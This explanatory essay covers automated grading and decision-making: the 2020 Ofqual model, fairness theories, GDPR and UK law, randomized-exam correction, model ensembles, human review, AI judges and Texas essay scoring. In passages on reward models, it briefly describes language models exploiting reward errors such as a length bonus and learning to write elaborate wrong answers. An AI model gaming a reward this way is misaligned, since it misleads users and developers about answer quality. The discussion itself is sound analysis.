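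In *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue that even a very accurate rule may not suit a given person. They propose a right under which a decision-maker, before applying a rule, should take enough care to rule out that the person is an exception, and more care when a mistake would do more harm. They would have the decision-maker consider how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain its prediction about her is, and what she stands to lose.

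The 2020 model took little account of individuals, was often wrong in testing and could make students lose their university places, so the duty of care was strong. Ofqual's board believed that it could not identify the right grades for unusual students from its data. Under Cen and Raghavan's proposal, that would have been a reason to get more evidence about those students before issuing their grades. This would have taken considerable effort, since people might have had to look at the work of hundreds or thousands of students in a few weeks.

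The philosopher Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, named after the protesters' chant, reaches a similar conclusion about why the 2020 model was unfair. The records of past results were complete, and it was reasonable to use them to correct for differences in how schools graded. The model was unfair because it tied each student's grade so closely to the school's record, when the grade was supposed to reflect that student's achievement.

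Parts of Stinson's account are too strong, including the claim that a school that had never had an A* could not get one. In the earlier example of a class of 20, a second outstanding student would have been enough for the school to get an A*.

Stinson also calls the model *oppressive*, using conditions from the philosophers Liao and Huebner. On their account, something is oppressive if it is biased in the same direction as an unjust social system, is a product of that system, and helps to keep it going. Stinson argues that the model's designers failed to consider talented students at weak schools, but Ofqual had considered them, and the model's grades did not widen the gap between richer and poorer students. The exemption for small classes, which favoured independent schools, is better evidence for Stinson's view.

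### When arbitrariness wrongs someone

An arbitrary rule may harm nobody. Stinson gives the example of alphabetical order, which is a good way to divide people between registration desks at a conference. But in 2020, school boards in the Toronto area used it to assign pupils to online classes and did not hire enough teachers in time. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of whom were Chinese-Canadian, waited two weeks longer for lessons to start.

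Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision does not usually wrong the person it affects. If one employer rejects an applicant for an arbitrary reason, she can apply to another. The moral problem arises when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, because the same quirk can then lead all of them to reject her.

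Suppose that a student deserves a place at each of five universities, and that each one wrongly refuses 20% of such students. If they make their mistakes independently, almost nobody loses all five places. If they all rely on one grade, and that grade is wrong for 20% of students, the results are very different:

| Wrongful refusals per student | Independent decisions | One shared grade |
|---|---|---|
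| None | 32.8% | 80% |
| One to four | 67.2% | 0% |
| All five | 0.03% | 20% |
| Average number | 1 | 1 |

The average number of mistakes is the same, so checking overall accuracy would show no difference. With the shared grade, more students have no mistakes made about them, but one in five is left without a place.

The 2020 grades clearly fit the circumstances that worry Creel and Hellman. Ofqual made every exam board use the same model, and universities across the country used the grades. But students also take the same grade to every university when it comes from an ordinary exam, or from the teachers' grades that replaced the calculated ones, even if they were unlucky enough to have a strict examiner or teachers who graded cautiously. Creel and Hellman's argument therefore does more to explain why errors in national grades matter so much than to explain what was special about the model.

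They propose adding some randomness so that different institutions do not all exclude the same people. That could work for employers screening job applications, but it would be hard to defend for A levels, since a student could hold an A at one university and a B at another for the same work. Universities could instead look at other evidence about students with doubtful grades, much as Tim Oates had suggested.

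A person could have a complaint even if she had other options. A public exam authority claims to measure what students have achieved. If it gives a student a D in chemistry for reasons unrelated to her achievement in the subject, it has not done what it said it would, even if many universities would overlook the grade.

### What European law gives individuals

A 1978 French law barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for any decision that assessed a person's behaviour, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The idea survives in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The article covers solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing someone credit online.

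Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. European regulators' guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful, so a decision still falls under Article 22 if an employee approves every score without thinking.

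The GDPR still applied in the UK in August 2020, but Ofqual argued that its grades were not automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff were involved. The argument has some force, since no student could get a grade without a teacher's ranking. But in a large class no person decided how many As there would be, or checked whether a student's calculated grade made sense. The government withdrew the grades before any court ruled on the point.

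Later judgments have made it harder to avoid Article 22 by dividing a decision between organisations. SCHUFA, a German company, sells banks scores that predict whether people will repay loans. It could say that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023, however, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if clients give it "a determining role" (*The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). The German court that referred the case had found that banks relied strongly on the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). By the same reasoning, a company whose AI marks essays might itself be making an automated decision if a college nearly always accepts its marks.

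Another case concerned the explanation people can demand. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to know which of his personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but it might be appropriate to tell him how much the result would have changed with different data (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

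A student in 2020 could have been given a short explanation of this kind. In Ofqual's example of a class of 35, the student ranked 18th might have learned that the model had allowed for 17 grades at B or above, and that she would have got a B if she had ranked one place higher. She would have understood exactly what had happened but still had no reason to think her chemistry was worth a C, because a full explanation of an arbitrary result may only make its arbitrariness clearer.

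Enforcement can also take years. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without adequate human review. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, and that Uber planned to appeal. A large fine may change how companies behave, but one that takes years would come too late to help a student who needs a university place in September.

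### The UK's new rules

The UK has since moved away from the European approach. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22, with full effect from 5 February 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) reports that the UK's data protection regulator, then called the ICO, described the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

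| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions taken solely by automated means | Forbidden, with exceptions | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Decisions using sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity | Need explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Need explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority |
| Right to human intervention and to contest the decision | Guaranteed where the decision rests on a contract or consent | Guaranteed for all such decisions |

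The UK rules are weaker than the EU's for many private companies, but the comparison is less clear for exam grades. In the EU, an exam authority would probably rely on a national law that authorised its method and set the safeguards. In the UK, the Act itself gives a student with a fully automated grade the right to get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

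Much depends on how the regulator and the courts interpret those rights. The Act does not specify what evidence a reviewer must consider. An exam board might argue that it had met its duty by letting a student contest errors in the data, as in the original plan for 2020, even if nobody looked at her work. Ministers can add requirements and define what counts as meaningful human involvement. The regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance in March 2026, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions is to follow. In November, the regulator still called its guidance on the subject "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

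### The delayed rules for AI in education

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include some systems used in education, such as those that evaluate school exams (Euronews, 2025). The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force less than a week earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

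The main reason was that the detailed technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and by then had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. So a school that uses AI to mark exams in 2026 must already comply with Article 22 where it applies, but not yet with the AI Act's high-risk rules.

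According to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, after disagreement between governments delayed a vote.

Even when the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, they may not cover every method like Ofqual's. The 2020 model consisted of tables and arithmetic that people had specified in advance, so it might not count as AI under the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated decisions whatever the technique.

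## How can group calibration be traded against individual accuracy?

How much individual accuracy a judgment needs depends on what it is used for. The National Reference Test, which Ofqual uses to check whether attainment in England is changing, needs only accurate averages. Ofqual's *The National Reference Test teachers and headteachers guide* calls it a "no-stakes" test because no student or school gets a result. Likewise, a developer who wants to know which of two AI systems is better can use a judge that makes many mistakes, provided the mistakes affect both systems equally.

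That isn't good enough for failing a student or rejecting an applicant, because errors that cancel out in an average still affect individual people.

The signals that developers use to train AI systems fall between these cases. A reward is not a decision about a person, and random errors in the training data largely cancel out. If 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but labellers click the wrong button 10% of the time, A still wins 82% of the comparisons and the reward model still ranks it first. A consistent error, such as a bonus for length, does not cancel out, because the language model learns to exploit it. The trained system also answers one person at a time. A reward model therefore has to do more than be right on average, but not every reward has to be defensible.

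Some statistical methods change the balance between group calibration and individual accuracy using only the data a designer already has. Multicalibration checks forecasts within many overlapping groups, and limited translation caps how far shrinkage can move one person's estimate. Better evidence can improve both, but collecting it costs money.

### More evidence about each person

Asking a student more questions makes her grade more accurate without using anyone else's record. But it takes longer, and the questions have to be comparable to the ones other students get.

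Online exams often give each student a random selection from a larger bank of questions, which makes cheating harder. Such an exam is fair in expectation, because every student has the same chance of getting hard questions, but its result may not be fair. Suppose half the questions in the bank are easy and half are hard, and a student would get 90% of the easy ones right and 50% of the hard ones. Her average over the whole bank would be 70%. If she draws seven easy questions and three hard ones, her expected score is 78%, but with three easy and seven hard it is 62%.

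Chen, Hartline and Zoeter (2023), in *Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams*, tested a correction. They used the Bradley–Terry formula, with the student competing against the question:

P(student i answers question j correctly) = e^a_i / (e^a_i + e^d_j)

Here a_i is the student's ability and d_j is the question's difficulty. Their program estimates both from the whole class's answers. It then predicts how each student would have done on the questions she was not given, and grades her on the whole question bank.

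The simulations used a formula fitted to a real exam in which 35 students had answered all 22 questions. In each simulated exam, every student got a random ten of those questions. With simple averaging, the unluckiest student's expected grade was about 13 percentage points away from her expected score on all 22. With the correction, the gap was 1.6 points.

The correction reduced total error much less. The table splits the average squared error into the part from the draw of questions and the part from chance in a student's answers. The typical error is the square root of the total.

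| Grading method | Error from the draw | Error from chance in answering | Total | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.0033 | 0.0170 | 0.0203 | 14.2 points |
| Corrected grade | 0.00004 | 0.0188 | 0.0188 | 13.7 points |

The correction removed almost all the unfairness of the draw, but ten questions are too few to measure anyone precisely. The correction also added a little random error because the program had to estimate the questions' difficulties from a small class. When Chen and colleagues hid some of the real answers and predicted each student's score on the full exam, the correction reduced squared error by 16% to 20% when more than ten answers per student remained, but was no better than simple averaging when five or fewer remained.

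The corrected grades are also harder to explain. Two students who each get six out of ten questions right can receive different grades because of how their classmates did. This is easier to defend than the 2020 model because the classmates' answers show how hard the questions were, much as they do when an exam board sets a grade boundary. But the program sometimes gives a student full credit for a question she never saw, and a student who loses marks in the same way could reasonably object.

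### Several models, and the option not to decide

Averaging several models or markers reduces the influence of any one of them. It takes more computing or more marking, and it can't correct a mistake they all make. A group of models, called an *ensemble*, can also be set to give no judgment when the models' outputs differ.

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues tested both ideas on medical images. They trained 1,500 models on five kinds of image, including chest X-rays and breast ultrasounds. For each kind of image and each model design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer.

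In the main experiment, which used 1,000 of the models, statistical tests could distinguish only two from the best model of the same kind. Choosing the model with the highest validation score did not help much, because models that did well on the validation images often did worse on the test images. Yet the choice of model could change a patient's result. For one design, at least two of the 50 models disagreed on half of the breast ultrasounds. For blood cells, the lowest figure was 1.2%.

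The researchers then formed ensembles of two, five and ten models, which gave a diagnosis only if every member agreed. Suppose that 90% of all possible models would label a scan healthy, so a single model picked at random has a 10% chance of labeling it diseased. Ten models picked at random will almost never all label it diseased, but they will all label it healthy only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the ensemble otherwise abstains. The choice of models is now very unlikely to reverse the patient's diagnosis, but it still affects whether a doctor looks at the scan.

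The table shows how often a second model, or a second ensemble of ten, gave the same diagnosis for one of the four designs, ResNet50:

| Images | Single models | Ensembles of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Abdominal CT scans | 95.9% | 97.5% |
| Eye scans | 94.6% | 96.2% |
| Breast ultrasounds | 90.0% | 87.9% |

The figures for ensembles cover only the images that the first ensemble diagnosed. They understate stability, because an image could not count as stable if the second ensemble abstained. When the ensembles gave a diagnosis, it was also more often correct. The main drawback was that more patients got no automated diagnosis, and larger ensembles abstained more often.

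Agreement did not guarantee accuracy, because on some X-rays all the models made the same mistake and the ensembles did not abstain. Lockfisch and colleagues also found that a larger model made predictions more stable when it was more accurate. When it was no more accurate, overall stability barely changed, but different patients got the unstable predictions. The researchers recommend sending cases where the models disagree to doctors, but did not test how well doctors would decide them.

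### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases. It is 95% accurate on 800 of them and 60% accurate on the other 200, so it makes 40 + 80 = 120 errors on average. If it sends the 200 hard cases to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the reviewer makes 20 errors on average and the total falls to 60.

The table shows what happens if the arrangement works less well. It assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate on easy and hard cases.

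| Arrangement | Errors in the 200 cases set aside | Errors in the other 800 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System decides everything | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Reviewer decides the 200 hard cases | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Reviewer decides all 1,000 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Only half the cases sent for review are hard ones | 20 | 75 | 95 |
| System picks 200 cases at random for review | 20 | 96 | 116 |
| Reviewer accepts the system's answer half the time | 50 | 40 | 90 |
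| Reviewer always accepts the system's answer | 80 | 40 | 120 |

Most of the benefit comes from picking the right cases to review. If the system's confidence is no better than chance at identifying its errors, reviewing 200 cases prevents only four errors. Reviewing every case would be worse than reviewing 200, because this reviewer is less accurate than the system on the easy ones. Even when review works as planned, 40 of the 60 remaining errors are in cases that nobody reviews, so the people affected still need a way to appeal.

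*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of arrangement with a stronger AI in place of the human reviewer. JEV is a cheap AI judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict. When JEV gave a low-confidence verdict on which of two answers was better, the researchers sent the pair to OpenAI's much more expensive GPT-6. They sent 31% of the 1,610 pairs. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

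Confidence was useful but not always right. JEV was at least 90% confident in 12% to 21% of its errors on pairs, and GPT-6 in 25% to 41% of its errors. When judging free-form prose without a reference text, every language model remained confident but did little better than chance. On two new sets of tasks, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy, but only by passing on 74% of the pairs. Li and colleagues therefore recommend setting the confidence threshold with labelled cases from the same task. With about 100 such cases, the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy fell from about 45% to about 5% when the threshold was chosen cautiously.

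A designer can also set the threshold to meet a target error rate. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) does this for AI judges that check factual answers. An unsure judge searches the web and tries again, then abstains if it is still unsure. The method sets the thresholds by counting errors among accepted verdicts in a test set and calculating how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If 10 of 200 accepted verdicts are wrong, the observed rate is 5%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 8%. To show with the same confidence that the true rate is at most 5%, a designer would need at least 59 accepted verdicts, even if none were wrong.

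This guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the test cases, and it needs a correction if the designer tries many thresholds. It covers the accepted verdicts only as a group, so with an error rate of 5%, all the errors could still fall on one kind of student.

### When the reviewer sees the machine's answer

A human reviewer who simply follows the machine only adds delay, though lawmakers often treat human review as a safeguard. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually direct test of whether reviewers pass on a machine's arbitrary choices.

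In the 2021–22 admissions cycle, officers at a highly selective US university saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. Researchers had trained two models to predict admission, one on applicants from a single earlier year and the other on two years' applicants. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. The average gap across all applicants was 1.5 points. For each application, the researchers picked at random which model's score the officers would see.

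Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (standard error 0.33, p = 0.21). The difference did not grow consistently when the two scores were further apart.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made little difference to admissions, but their experiment could have missed an effect that mattered to applicants. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of applicants get in, so an extra percentage point would improve someone's chances by a quarter.

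The setting also made it easy for officers to disregard the scores. They were experienced, they read whole applications, and the university used the scores to help direct their attention and set no cutoff. The officers may have given the scores little weight, or used them but ignored small differences. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also doesn't show that the officers would have corrected a mistaken score, because selective admissions has no agreed right answer to compare their decisions with.

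Evidence from other settings is mixed. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which people overseeing an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate, but in another, child welfare workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. An institution can test its own reviewers by slipping in cases where it knows the machine is wrong. It can also ask them to decide before they see the machine's answer, which takes more time but prevents them from deferring to it.

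### Borderline marks and ties

A second marker is most useful for work that is close to a boundary, but not for work that is right on it. Suppose each marker's errors have a standard deviation of 4 marks, and the exam board averages two independent marks:

| True mark above the pass mark | Chance of failing, one marker | Chance of failing, two markers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 31% | 24% |
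| 5 | 11% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.02% |

If only the pass mark matters, the board can save money by re-marking only the scripts near it. With many grades, it saves much less because more scripts are near a boundary. If each grade is 10 marks wide and the marks are evenly spread, 80% of scripts are within 4 marks of a boundary. Re-marking only borderline scripts also misses large errors, such as the Massachusetts essay that got 0 when a teacher thought it deserved 6 out of 7.

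The board could instead give students the higher of the two marks. That protects them from a harsh marker, but it raises the average by about 2.3 marks even if both markers are fair. The board would give up some group calibration so that fewer students get less than they deserve.

Another option is to report the uncertainty, for example by telling a university that a student's work is worth a B or a C. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) proposes a similar approach for AI judges, in which the judge gives a shortlist that probably contains the answer people would prefer, and names a single winner only when it can certify the choice. Reporting the uncertainty is more honest than giving a single grade, and it lets a university look for other evidence. But a university with one place left still has to choose, and whoever receives the result may ignore the uncertainty. The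 News-Journal reported that Michelle Rinehart, a Texas superintendent, complained that the state's school ratings use test scores without allowing for any margin of error.

When the evidence can't separate people, an institution can openly draw lots. Suppose a university has 40 places, 30 applicants who clearly deserve one, and 20 more whom it can't tell apart. A lottery for the last ten places gives each of the 20 a 50% chance. If the university chose by tiny differences in score instead, the result might depend on which model it happened to use, even though the method looks more principled. Separate lotteries at different universities would also spread the rejections among applicants, as Creel and Hellman suggest.

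A lottery's result is still arbitrary for each applicant, and a lottery wastes information if an interview could have told the applicants apart. Lotteries are also unsuitable for grades, which are supposed to describe what a student achieved.

### What to measure before release

A developer should test an automated judgment on cases that played no part in its development, and measure more than average accuracy:

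| What to measure | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Error by case and by size of group | Compare each result with careful human judgments. Report how many are wrong and by how much, separately for small and large groups. |
| Stability | Rerun the system, then retrain it with different random numbers. Count the people whose results change. |
| Worst cases | Search for the largest errors, for example by rereading every long essay that scored zero. |
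| Whether an appeal could correct an error | Plant known errors and see whether the appeals process finds and fixes them. |

Results for small groups need a margin of error. If the true error rate is 10%, a test on 20 people has a 12% chance of finding no errors. NZCER (2026), an educational research organisation, reviewed New Zealand's automated marker and examined outliers and bias between subgroups as well as the overall distribution of scores.

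Texas's automated essay scorer must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with each other, and its scores must have a similar distribution to theirs, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). The agency checks both requirements for each question. These are sensible checks of individual accuracy and distribution matching, but they still measure averages over everyone who answers a question.

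The scorer also estimates its confidence in each score. It sends low-confidence answers to people, along with unusual ones, such as those whose vocabulary does not overlap with the training answers. Low-confidence answers are often on the border between two scores, so this works much like second marking near a boundary. The state could check the routing by having people re-mark a random sample of the high-confidence answers.

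Breaking the errors down by grade would be especially useful. In 2025, about 28% of the reading tests that Texas districts sent for re-marking changed scores, but about 70% of those from third-graders did. Districts choose tests whose scores look too low, which inflates both figures but does not alone obviously explain the gap. Dallas sent in roughly 450 third-grade tests, and 85% came back with higher scores, many by 4 points or more on a 10-point scale. A check for worst cases before release might have found such errors earlier.

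The software does not learn from one answer to the next, so rerunning it on the same answer should give the same score. A better test of stability would be to retrain it on a different sample of human-marked answers and count how many scores change.

Appeals in Texas can correct errors, because a person rereads the student's answer. In spring 2026, schools made 64,489 requests, up from 21,620 the year before, and more than 13,300 reading scores rose. Computers had originally marked 58% of the answers whose scores rose and people had marked 42%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which cites The Texas Tribune. The software was therefore not the only source of error, and people's share was disproportionately high, since they mark only about a quarter of all answers. But this isn't a fair test of human markers,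 because they get the answers that are hard for the software to score.

Access to these appeals is uneven. At one Dallas high school, re-marking raised 22 of 59 scores and turned seven fails into passes. The principal doubted that many parents there would have risked the $50 fee if the district had not asked on their behalf. A re-marked score may not be more accurate. A Texas judge who ruled against districts that had challenged the software pointed out that re-marking shows whether two markers agree, but not which of them was right. Scores can only rise on appeal, so re-marking also pushes the state average up slightly.

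The same list applies differently to a reward model such as Skywork-Reward-V2, which Li and colleagues tested alongside the AI judges. It scores each answer separately, so swapping the order of two answers can't change which one wins. But its scores are not probabilities, so a developer who wanted it to abstain would first have to find out how far apart two scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

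To measure errors by case, the developer could question the same people repeatedly to find groups with steady preferences, then check how often the model's answer matches each group's preference, including the small groups. To test stability, the developer could retrain the model from a different random start or a different base model and count how often the highest-scoring answer changes.

To find the worst cases, the developer could have a language model search for answers with very high rewards, then ask people to read them. The developer should also check whether style can hide mistakes from the reward model. JEV was 13.5 points less accurate than GPT-6 on pairs in which the wrong answer was written more elaborately, and a chatbot trained with a reward model that had this weakness would learn to write elaborate wrong answers.

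Appeals are the hardest item on the list to apply, because users never see the rewards. If a user complains about an answer, the developer can add a new comparison to the training data, but one comparison among hundreds of thousands will rarely change anything. For matters of taste, it would be quicker to let users choose the kind of answer they want or to use personalised rewards. If the reward model favours a false answer, the developer has to correct the reward model.
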